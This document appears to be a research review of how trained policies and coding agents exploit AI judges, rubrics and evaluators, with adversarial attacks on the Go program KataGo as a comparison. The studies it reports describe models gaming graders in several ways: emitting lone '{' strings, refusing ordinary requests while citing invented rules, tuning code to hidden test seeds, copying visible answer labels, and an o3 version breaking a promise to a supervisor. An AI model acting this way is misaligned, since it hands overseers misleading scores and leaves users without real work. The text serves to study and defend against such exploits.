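Attacks transferred much better to judges built from the attacker's own surrogate model. One safety judge was built from LLaVA, another open model. When the researchers altered unsafe pictures using a LLaVA model, the judge's average score for them rose from 27 to 61. A second safety judge, built from Qwen2.5-VL, went from 35 to 62 on images altered using that model. Further training for safety judgments hadn't removed the errors both judges inherited. Keeping a judge's weights secret may therefore protect it less than it seems to if the judge was built from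 a public model.

Hiding the scoring prompt also did little to stop the attack when the attacker had the model. The attack worked with very different kinds of prompts, though it didn't target any particular judge's prompt or scoring rule. With one short safety prompt, it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score for unsafe pictures from 28 to 83.

Text exploits can transfer between judges even when the attacker never uses the target's gradients or scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the small judges to train policies. One policy, based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule that forbade them, and assess its own refusal favourably. Both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b gave these answers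 nearly full marks.

The researchers then tested the policy on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the policy's training, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy won 89.6% of the creative-writing comparisons, which put it above several much stronger models, and 39.1% of the "hard prompt" comparisons. A second policy, also trained without GPT-4.1 but against a judge that compares pairs of answers, won 90.8% of the creative-writing comparisons and 86.2% of the hard-prompt ones.

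Policies trained against small judges that had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning also earned undeserved high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the small judges had learned only from its scores, the policies earned top marks in training while gpt-oss-120b rated them worse and worse. A small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers didn't predict whether exploits would transfer. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, a 14B judge trained only on scores reached 87.8 and the 4B judge trained on the reasoning reached 85.9, but only the 4B judge's exploits transferred. Training on a judge's reasoning apparently reproduces more of its errors than training on its scores does, so publishing a judge's reasoning may help attackers build a better surrogate.

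Liu and colleagues rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times, including with rules aimed at this exploit, but the model still accepted the answers.

The 90% win rate may not generalize. Policies based on two other models did worse with GPT-4.1 as the judge, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are also both from OpenAI, and may share more errors than unrelated judges would. Still, the contrast with the altered images is large. One possible reason is that pixel alterations depend on the details of a particular network, while many judges tend to accept false claims in plain language.

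### The attack on KataGo

Experiments on programs that play the board game Go test these ideas against a much more capable system. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Its neural network is the evaluator, and it estimates KataGo's chance of winning from any position. KataGo chooses its moves by looking ahead and comparing the estimates for the positions it might reach. E is the network's estimate, and Q is KataGo's real chance of winning. An exploit is a position that KataGo rates as winning although it is about to lose. The attacker can't submit such a position directly and has to lure KataGo into it, one legal move at a time.

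In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) gave their attacker something close to query access. It could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but it couldn't read the weights or compute gradients through them. The attacker was a Go program that started from random weights and learned by playing against frozen versions of KataGo, beginning with early, weak ones and moving on to stronger ones as it improved. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

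The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that didn't look ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo may pass, this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

So they trained another attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. This attacker found a different weakness. It lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures the whole group. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo, which examined 4,096 continuations per move. The researchers estimate that this much search makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million continuations per move, which can take over an hour on good consumer hardware.

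Amateurs can beat the attacker at Go, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the ring. KataGo typically puts its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and this estimate drops only shortly before the capture, often just one move before. More lookahead helps KataGo but can't fully make up for a network that misjudges the positions at the end of the search.

Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against such opponents. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because it predicted its opponents' replies as if they were KataGo.

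People transferred the exploit far more successfully than the computer attacker did. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would make a human professional almost certain to win. He beat Leela Zero too, and other players have since used the exploit against several more programs, including FineArt, whose code is secret. The expert had understood the general idea and could adapt it to whatever the opponent did, whereas the computer attacker had learned a strategy fitted to KataGo's replies.

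KataGo's code and weights had been public since 2019 and the program had many users, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the ring error before they did, presumably because ordinary play rarely produces it. A search aimed at KataGo's weaknesses found the error using a fraction of the computation that went into training KataGo. After that, a person could learn to exploit it from some game records alone.

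The Go experiment is only partly comparable to training against a judge or a reward model. The Go attacker learns from the real result of each game, so it receives Q. A policy in training receives only E, so it cannot distinguish an exploit from a good answer. The Go attacker also benefits when KataGo overrates KataGo's own position, whereas a policy benefits when the judge overrates the policy's answer. Some of KataGo's mistakes also come from its choice of moves as well as its estimates. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether a very capable evaluator can have serious, findable errors than about how quickly reward-based training would find them.

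### Three defenses for Go programs

Go should favour the defender, since the programs are superhuman and the attacker can only make legal moves. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. For each one, they trained new attackers that, like the earlier ones, could run the defended network but not read its weights.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defense, which was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with the ring. This began in December 2022, and a version from December 2023 never lost to the original attacker. But after further training against that version, which took 8% as much computation as the defense had, the attacker won as much as 92% of games with only a slight change in strategy. The developer then added some of the new attack positions to KataGo's training. Another attacker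 still beat a May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo used 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but worked less well when KataGo looked further ahead.

For the second defense, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. With modest lookahead, the final KataGo beat the attackers from all earlier rounds almost every time. But the last attacker, trained with about a quarter as much computation as the defender, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

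A separate attacker that had never encountered the intermediate versions won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. When the defender used 4,096 visits, the attacker won only 4%, and more training didn't seem to help. Extra lookahead had not protected the original KataGo in this way, so the nine rounds did make the program harder to exploit.

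The researchers' third idea was that the ring might exploit a weakness of convolutional networks, which all the affected open-source programs used. These networks build up their view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and might fail to recognize a large ring as one group. So the researchers trained a strong Go program with a transformer instead. A retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause. They suspect self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself, because a program that never builds such rings doesn't learn to judge them. If they are right, the programs share an error because their training lacks the same positions, and changing the architecture doesn't add them.

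Defending against any attack that stayed the same took little computation. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. The attackers still succeeded because they adapted last and needed to find only one variation that the defender hadn't trained against. The variations look almost the same to a human player, and a beginner who has learned to watch for one can handle the others, but KataGo's training didn't generalize in this way.

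The old attackers nearly always lost to the defended programs, and became effective again only after thousands more games against them. An attacker without access to a new version would have had to rely on exploits that the defender had already learned to counter, or on a person who could adapt those exploits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender could also keep updating while attackers are learning to exploit it. In their experiments, the defender did not change while each attacker trained, just as a judge with fixed weights does not change during a training run.

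## Training experiments with a judge the policy cannot read

The attackers in the previous section set out to find errors. A policy in training that can't read its judge can learn to exploit an error only after it happens to produce a bad answer that the judge accepts. For example, if a judge would accept a lone "{" as the solution to a math problem, a policy that always writes out a solution will never learn to exploit that error.

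### How often a rewarded exploit turns up

In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues combined these two conditions in a formula. Let N be the number of answers the policy writes per training step, p the probability that it produces a certain kind of bad answer (its propensity), and FPR the judge's false-positive rate for that kind. Then

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times \text{FPR}$$

is the expected number of rewarded exploits of that kind per step. Developers can measure p and FPR before training, by sampling the starting policy and by showing the bad answers to the judge.

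To test the formula, they trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on math problems. A judge model compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. They studied 14 kinds of answer that contain no solution but that judges sometimes accept, including "{", "Thought process:" and a bare claim to be correct.

The original model almost never wrote exploits, so Lyu and colleagues raised its propensity to do so. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of them with exploits. Each kind of exploit made up 0.3% of the examples for one starting policy, 1.2% for another and 4% for a third, and which policy got which share varied by exploit. They therefore tested the same judge against each exploit at three propensities.

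The 36 main runs used seven judges, and three of the runs used an unseeded policy. Each run lasted 300 steps of 256 answers. An exploit spread in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure. That exploit had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two.

The judge R1-Distill-Verifier accepted "{" on 63% of problems. A policy that writes "{" 1.2% of the time would receive 256 × 0.012 × 0.63 ≈ 1.9 rewards per step for it, which is about the lowest exposure at which exploitation appeared in the main runs.

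Exposure also predicted when exploitation would start. The fitted line puts the onset at step

$$t \approx \frac{280}{\text{exposure}^{1.03}},$$

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. An exposure of 2 gives an onset near step 140, and an exposure of 4 gives one near step 70. The likely reason is that an exploit takes off after a certain number of rewards. The 12 exploits that spread first had each collected between 234 and 804.

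Because exploits made up a large share of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, about a quarter, Lyu and colleagues ran six more with only two kinds of exploit, together 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that one exploit had higher exposure and the other had either higher propensity or a higher false-positive rate. The exploit with higher exposure spread first in all six runs, within the time range they had recorded beforehand.

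### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Twelve of the 24 core runs used hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the other 12 used easy problems, which it solved five to seven times. Exploits spread in seven of the runs on hard problems and in none of the runs on easy problems, although some exploits had an exposure as high as 9.4 on the easy problems.

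GRPO's scaling of rewards within each group explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight answers, each accepted answer gets a weight of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

When one answer in eight is accepted, this gives the weight of about 2.5 from the earlier example. At first, the judges that could be fooled accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.7 to 2.0. They accepted nearly two thirds of the answers to easy problems, which gives a weight of only 0.7 to 0.8.

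The exploits also faced weaker competition on hard problems. "{" with its 63% acceptance rate is far better than an honest attempt there, but about equal to one at an easy problem. (The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not account for the whole contrast.)

This suggests that a hidden judge is most at risk early in training on difficult tasks, where honest work rarely earns anything.

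### Protection or delay

Before seeding, only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers belonged to any of the 14 kinds. Even if a judge accepted all 19, the exposure would be below 0.03. The three unseeded runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps.

If the fitted line held at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin after roughly 10,000 steps, or 2.7 million answers. That is about 35 times as long as these runs, but only half of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. If so, the judge's secrecy and the rarity of the exploits would have delayed exploitation until long after these short runs ended.

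But the extrapolation goes far beyond the data. The figure of 0.03 pools all 14 kinds of exploit and assumes a judge that accepts everything, so the exposure of any single exploit was probably much lower. Exploits can also become rarer during training. Seeded ones tended to fade unless the judge rewarded them, and a policy that learns to solve more problems has less to gain from cheating. On the other hand, Lyu and colleagues looked only for those 14 known kinds in one small model, and a larger model might produce others.

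Seeding shows what happens once a policy sometimes writes an exploit, but not how a policy comes to write one. A real policy might learn to do so from fine-tuning data or from an earlier training run against another judge, and it would then write exploits much more often from the start.

Blocking the first exploit delayed exploitation only briefly. In two further runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had spread first in the corresponding main run. A different exploit spread instead, 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

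An exploit whose initial exposure is below 1.9 can still take over later in training. In three of the six runs with two exploits, the second exploit started with an exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 but later replaced the first. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, so once the first filled most of each group, only the second could still score above the group average.

Reducing the false-positive rate worked better. A judge called xVerify accepted each of the 14 seeded strings on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy learned to exploit it.

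### Judges that often accept ordinary mistakes

A judge without access to the correct answer makes errors, but a policy won't necessarily find them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policies, of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school math problems. The judge was given only the problem and the proposed solution, and the reward it gave depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked if the final answer was correct.

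These judges accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training, so no seeding was necessary. The table shows results for the smaller policy with five of the judges. The false-positive rates use a threshold at which each judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. The policy's initial accuracy on new problems was 33%.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Policy's accuracy at step 150 |
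|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |

Each step used 64 answers, so the policy had made fewer than 10,000 queries by step 150. None of the 12 combinations of policy and judge raised average accuracy by more than four points at any time. When Wang rewarded the larger policy for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about five points. The smaller policy gained only about two points with that reward, too little to distinguish from chance, so the judges can't be the only reason it failed to improve.

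The exploits were fluent solutions that contained a mistake, so a list of forbidden strings could not block them. In one example, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and still got a high score from the 7B judge.

Wang tested whether the speed of exploitation depends on the judge's own ability or on its lead over the policy. More able judges usually have larger leads, so separating the two factors requires cases where the less able judge has the larger lead. In one such case, a 3B judge was further ahead of a 0.5B policy than a 7B judge was ahead of a 1.5B policy. If the lead determined the speed, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to exploit. But its false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% in about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7B judge.

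How far exploitation went also depended on the judge. Judges that were better at scoring correct answers above wrong ones before training tended to have lower false-positive rates later. However, twelve combinations are too few to statistically separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment provides little evidence about policies much more capable than their judges.

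In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model its developers had built it from (98% compared with 93%), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and the older model in only one. This result is compatible with Wang's if accuracy tests measure errors only on the kinds of answers they contain. Such tests include ordinary wrong answers, like those Wang's policies used, but almost never a lone "{".

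The 7B judge's false-positive rate seemed to level off, but one of its four runs with the smaller policy lasted at most 250 steps, and the shortest lasted only 150. The rate might have kept climbing in a longer run. Exploits found against the 3B and 7B judges also fooled a Llama judge to some extent, while those found against the 1.5B judge hardly did.

### Errors that many prompts share

Exposure is the number of rewarded exploits a policy encounters, regardless of which prompts they belong to. The prompts can matter because the policy uses the same weights for all of them, so rewarding an answer on one prompt may make the policy more likely to give the same answer on others.

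Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The model had about 100,000 weights and learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with the numbers from 00 to 99 as possible answers. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong one. This kept the false-positive rate constant while the researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

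In a simple theory, training maximizes reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. The best policy then multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two accepted answers to the same problem have the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. Training would therefore make accepted answers more common without changing the share that are exploits.

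At the start of training, exploits made up about 13% of the probability of accepted answers. This share fell to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but rose to 16% on average when all 64 problems accepted the same one.

A short calculation gives the main reason. Let V be the policy's current pass rate and u the share of problems on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Where the verifier accepts the answer, it scores 1 − V above average, and where the verifier rejects it, it scores V below average. If all problems influence one another equally, the overall push is

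$$u(1-V)-(1-u)V=u-V.$$

An error that the judge accepts on many problems therefore spreads, while training on the other problems removes an error that it accepts on only a few. The push also weakens as the policy improves, so an error might spread early in training and shrink later. In the full version, u gives more weight to problems where the policy already tends to give that wrong answer. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that problems shared no weights, the dependence on u disappeared.

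The 16% average comes from ten runs that ended between 2% and 56%, half of them below the starting share. The shared error spread much more with a higher learning rate or with ordinary GRPO. So whether the error becomes more or less common depends on the training settings, but exploits did better with more sharing at every setting where training was stable.

When developers can fix only some of a judge's errors, their choice of which to fix can affect the trained policy's accuracy. Li and colleagues compared two patches that removed equally many wrong acceptances. One removed an error shared by all problems, and the other removed errors specific to single problems. The policy trained with the first patch was more accurate than the policy trained with the second, by 8 points at one learning rate and by 38 points at a higher one. The verifier's scores were nearly perfect in every case, so they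 did not show this difference.

It's unclear how much of this carries over to language models. The errors were identical two-digit strings the researchers had seeded, and nobody has yet measured u for a real judge. But many of the exploits described so far, such as "{" or an unjustified claim to be correct, work on most prompts, so by this argument they should spread more easily than a judge's scattered mistakes about particular facts.

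### Dropping rubric criteria at random

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria such as "mentions possible side effects" or "is well organized". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the judge marks as met. Some criteria are generic enough to recur on many prompts, so a trick that satisfies them raises the reward on almost every prompt.

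In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a new random 30% or 50% of each prompt's grading criteria at each training step. Within a step, they scored all answers to a prompt on the same criteria so that the scores stayed comparable. They trained policies with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge that cost about 20 times as much, graded answers to separate benchmark questions, but the policy never received these grades.

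Without dropout, the stronger judge's scores on the medical benchmark peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's scores kept rising to 72%. The science scores fell much further.

Dropout mainly slowed the later decline in scores. Peak scores were about the same with and without it. With half of the criteria dropped, the 8B policy's average score over steps 400 to 600 was 7 points higher on science and 2 points higher on medicine than without dropout. The largest gain on medicine for any policy was 3 points. The advantage remained after two full passes through the training data.

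A lot of exploitation remained with dropout. On science, the 8B policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 points without it. The training judge still credited about 30% of the criteria when the stronger judge rejected them, compared with 37% without dropout.

By the averaging argument for randomized evaluators, dropping criteria at random changes only the scale of the policy's expected incentives, so it isn't obvious why dropout should help. Yang and colleagues suggest that the noise itself is useful. Suppose one answer beats its group on a single criterion, and another beats it on ten equally weighted criteria. If half the criteria are dropped at random, the standard deviation of the first answer's advantage equals its mean, while the second's is only about a third of its mean. The noise may therefore slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion more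 than it slows broad improvement. They treat this as an intuition and haven't established it as the mechanism. If it is right, dropout delays exploitation but doesn't remove the reward for it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria state the same requirement, dropping each with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested Block Dropout, which groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the requirement disappears half the time. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over dropping criteria independently.

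Those smaller gains are uncertain because nearly every figure comes from a single run. Yang and colleagues ran each version twice in only one case, and there the two runs with independent dropout scored 26.2 and 23.1. That 3-point difference is as large as the biggest medical gain in the experiment, and the better run beat both runs with Block Dropout. The 7-point gain on science is more convincing, and the 4B and 1.7B policies also improved on science.

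### What the rubric leaves out

Neither randomly dropping criteria nor using a better judge can penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. They trained a 7B policy on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the judge. They then checked the results with three leading models from different companies.

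The policy never saw the rubrics during training, but it learned a good deal about them from its rewards. Mahmoud and colleagues had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference narrowed as training went on, so the policy increasingly wrote as if it had read the rubric. With the stronger judge, the narrowing continued until the end, but with the weaker judge it stopped or reversed partway through, at about the time when the answers stopped improving according to the three checking models. A plausible explanation is that the policy had begun to learn the judge's mistakes instead of the rubric.

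To track those mistakes, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three checking models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b. The stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, made about a seventh as many of these errors, but the mix of error types was almost the same. For example, both judges often gave credit for a criterion with two requirements when the answer met only one.

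A better judge largely prevented the growth in judging errors, but the resulting answers were not better overall. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checking models compare the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b against the original model. The checking models chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when they were not.

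On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness, about one for relevance and nearly one for factual correctness. The rubrics did little to discourage these losses, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble is much harder than listing what it should include. During training the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

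The judges without a rubric were also language models and may have their own biases. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't test whether adding negative criteria would solve the problem, so the link to the rubric's structure is only a correlation. But differences between judges can't easily explain the reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of preferences.

Hiding the judge from the policy does little about such gaps, because a policy doesn't need to discover anything unusual about the judge to write longer and more comprehensive answers. It already writes them sometimes, and the judge applies the rubric correctly when it rewards them.

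### Learning about a grader from text

In the experiments so far, the policy learns about its judge through rewards. A language model can also read about graders in documentation, research papers or discussions of earlier models. If it learns from these sources which behaviour a grader rewards, its propensity for that behaviour could rise before its first query. Raising an exploit's propensity from 0.01% to 1% would increase its exposure a hundredfold.

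Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how such information changes behaviour. They used versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about what OpenAI's grader rewards and what the company's leadership wants. The documents never showed a model acting on this information, so the fine-tuned versions couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

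The researchers used training to give the models this information instead of putting it in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or recognize a test and respond to that. For a fair comparison, they trained two copies of each version on opposite claims. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

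In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

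The late version had already broken its promise at about the same high rate before it read any documents. The documents most changed the behaviour of the copy that came to believe the grader rewarded honesty. The result is therefore better evidence that the model acts on its beliefs about its grader than that documents can make an honest model dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. During o3's training, the model increasingly chose the grader's preference over conflicting ones from users or leadership. Its choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model more responsive to information about graders in general, including information that didn't come from rewards.

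Models that had learned to cheat on coding tests also responded more to documents about the grader's preferences. When the documents reversed the grader's supposed preference, gpt-oss-120b changed how often it used a particular coding style by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that had learned to edit its test files changed by 86 points. The corresponding changes for another model, Kimi K2.5, were only 2 and 15 points.

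A policy that responds in this way could apply what it learned about one hidden judge to the next, or act on a published description of a judge it has never queried. Højmark and colleagues didn't train the models further after training them on the documents, so they didn't measure how much sooner a policy would find an exploit. They also trained each copy on about 20 million tokens about a single subject, which is far more concentrated than what a model would ordinarily read about its grader. Even then, the models often failed to recall the information in more complicated tasks.

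## Experiments that show or withhold the scoring code

An agent that can open files can read the scoring program, its test cases or even the correct answers, so it may not need rewards or documents to learn about its grader. In the experiments below, the agents' weights don't change, so any exploitation happens within a single task.

### A signal filter and its five test signals

*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It tests three systems in which a language model writes a program, an evaluator scores it, and the model uses the score to write a better version. CORAL-1 has one coding agent, and CORAL-4 is the same system with four agents that share notes. The third, EvoTrias, is the paper's own system, in which separate software chooses which earlier programs each agent builds on.

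The task was to write a filter that removes noise from a signal. The evaluator runs the filter on five fixed signals, each of a different type, such as a series of steps or a random walk. Its score combines several measures, including how smooth the output is and how closely it follows the true signal.

In the exposed setting, the agents could open the evaluator's source code. In the protected setting, their instructions forbade this and the software blocked any attempt. The agents received scores in both settings, so they still had query access in the protected one.

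Each system ran three times in each setting. Ai and colleagues then scored the final programs on the original five signals, on 25 new signals of the same five types, and on 20 shifted signals, which had wider ranges, five additional types and other kinds of noise.

| System | Evaluator | Original signals | New signals, same types | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL-1 | Exposed | 0.793 | 0.750 | 0.705 |
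| CORAL-1 | Protected | 0.664 | 0.646 | 0.639 |
| CORAL-4 | Exposed | 0.789 | 0.756 | 0.711 |
| CORAL-4 | Protected | 0.708 | 0.716 | 0.731 |
| EvoTrias | Exposed | 0.803 | 0.745 | 0.721 |
| EvoTrias | Protected | 0.733 | 0.732 | 0.741 |

Exposure raised the score by an average of 0.093 on the original signals, 0.052 on new signals of the same types, and 0.009 on the shifted signals. On the shifted signals, CORAL-1 gained 0.066, while CORAL-4 and EvoTrias each lost 0.020.

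The two losses could be due to chance. Elsewhere in the paper, three more protected EvoTrias runs with the same main settings averaged 0.760 on the original signals, 0.027 above the three runs in the table. The evidence that the gain shrinks is stronger, because in all three systems the exposed programs scored about 0.08 or 0.09 lower on the shifted signals than on the original signals, while the protected programs' scores changed by at most 0.025.

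An agent that reads the evaluator learns from the scoring rule what a good filter should achieve, which helps with any signal. It also sees the five test signals, which help only with those and similar signals. CORAL-1 had the lowest protected scores, so it may have had the most to learn from the scoring rule. With exposure, all three systems scored between 0.705 and 0.721 on the shifted signals, whereas their protected scores ranged from 0.639 to 0.741.

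One exposed program written by CORAL-1 shows how an agent can fit the test cases. The program classified each signal as one of the five types, then applied settings that, according to a comment in the code, the agent had tuned to the grader's fixed random seeds. It used a cruder filter for signals with fewer than 500 points, because the grader had none that short. It also copied the last input value into the output, which reduced one error term to zero. This program scored 0.809 on the original signals, 0.784 on new signals of the same types, and 0.688 on the shifted ones. A protected program from EvoTrias instead estimated the noise level from each signal, and scored 0.719, 0.724 and 0.730 on the same three sets.

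Exposure made less than 1% difference on a second task, arranging 26 circles in a square. The evaluator scores the arrangement the researchers want, so there are no unseen cases on which a program could do worse. Scores were also close to their ceiling, so exposure could raise them only slightly. An agent could still benefit from reading this kind of evaluator if the evaluator had a bug, such as a check that let circles overlap slightly.

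In the exposed setting, agents not only had access to the evaluator's code but were also pointed to it by the instructions and, in EvoTrias, encouraged to read it. Agents given access without these instructions might have used the code less. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports an audit of another program-writing system in which error messages revealed the location of the evaluator's file in 120 of 131 failed evaluations, but no program used that information.

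The same audit found three instances in which agents tried to work out the hidden test cases from the scores, for example by trying many random seeds. In one run, the agent claimed to have reproduced the hidden data, but only 1.1% of the values matched, about as many as expected by chance.

### Public labels and a hidden test set

In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can read the correct answers. They began with a small experiment on census data, in which an agent wrote a program to sort people into two groups. The agent received 600 training examples and 200 public test examples, all with correct labels. The researchers kept another 200 examples hidden. After each round, a simulated user reported the score on the public examples and asked for a better one.

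GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs reached 100% accuracy on the public examples by exploiting the visible labels, but accuracy on the hidden examples averaged about 81%. On average, GPT-5.4 first exploited the labels in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

The hidden examples revealed this exploitation but did not prevent it, because the agents were trying to raise the public score and never saw the hidden one. A user who looked only at the public score would have seen a perfect result.

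Hiding the public labels and reporting only the scores would have prevented the agents from copying the labels. Ten exact scores on 200 examples carry at most 77 bits, too few to reveal all 200 labels, although an agent could still have used the scores to overfit a little.

For their main experiment, Chen and colleagues built AgentPressureBench from 34 Kaggle competitions that use tabular, text or image data. Thirteen agents attempted each task three times, with up to 30 rounds per attempt. The agent exploited the public labels in 403 of the 1,326 runs (about 30%). The paper's conclusion gives 462, but the rates for individual model families fit 403 better. Exploitation occurred in all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 agents.

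GPT models mostly copied the labels into their answers. Claude models more often trained their programs on the labels, which is less obvious and doesn't always produce a perfect score. The researchers identified exploitation by having GPT-5.4 read the code, including code from its own runs. Its judgments matched those of the majority of human reviewers on 92% of the rounds checked. Most of its errors were missed exploits, so the true number of exploitative runs may be higher.

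More capable agents tended to exploit the labels more often. Chen and colleagues ranked the agents by their best hidden scores and compared this ranking with how often each exploited the public labels. The rank correlation peaked at 0.77 after five rounds and was 0.72 after all 30 (1 would mean identical rankings). The comparison included only 13 agents from four model families, so other differences between the families could explain part of the correlation. Exploitation can also lower an agent's measured capability. GPT-5.4 exploited the labels in 97% of its runs but ranked only slightly above the middle on hidden scores, partly because many of its runs ended soon after a perfect public score.

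The simulated users in these runs sent demanding messages such as "This still is not enough!!!" In a smaller test with four agents and three tasks, agents exploited the evaluator within the first five rounds in nine of 12 runs with demanding messages, three of 12 with milder messages, and five of 12 when the user swore at the agent, so more pressure didn't always lead to earlier exploitation.

### Telling the agent not to exploit the evaluator

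Chen and colleagues also used those four agents and three tasks to test whether instructions could prevent exploitation. Without a warning, the agents exploited the labels in all 12 runs. They exploited them in nine of 12 runs when told to treat the labels as part of a held-out test, and in one of 12 when explicitly prohibited from using the labels for training, tuning, calibration or prediction.

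With the softer reminder, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to train on the labels in a task about locating Japanese characters, but then copied them into its answers. It scored 1.00 on the public images and 0.01 on the hidden ones. The explicit prohibition worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a task about Russian text. The model proposed copying the answers, then reread the instructions and went back to ordinary methods.

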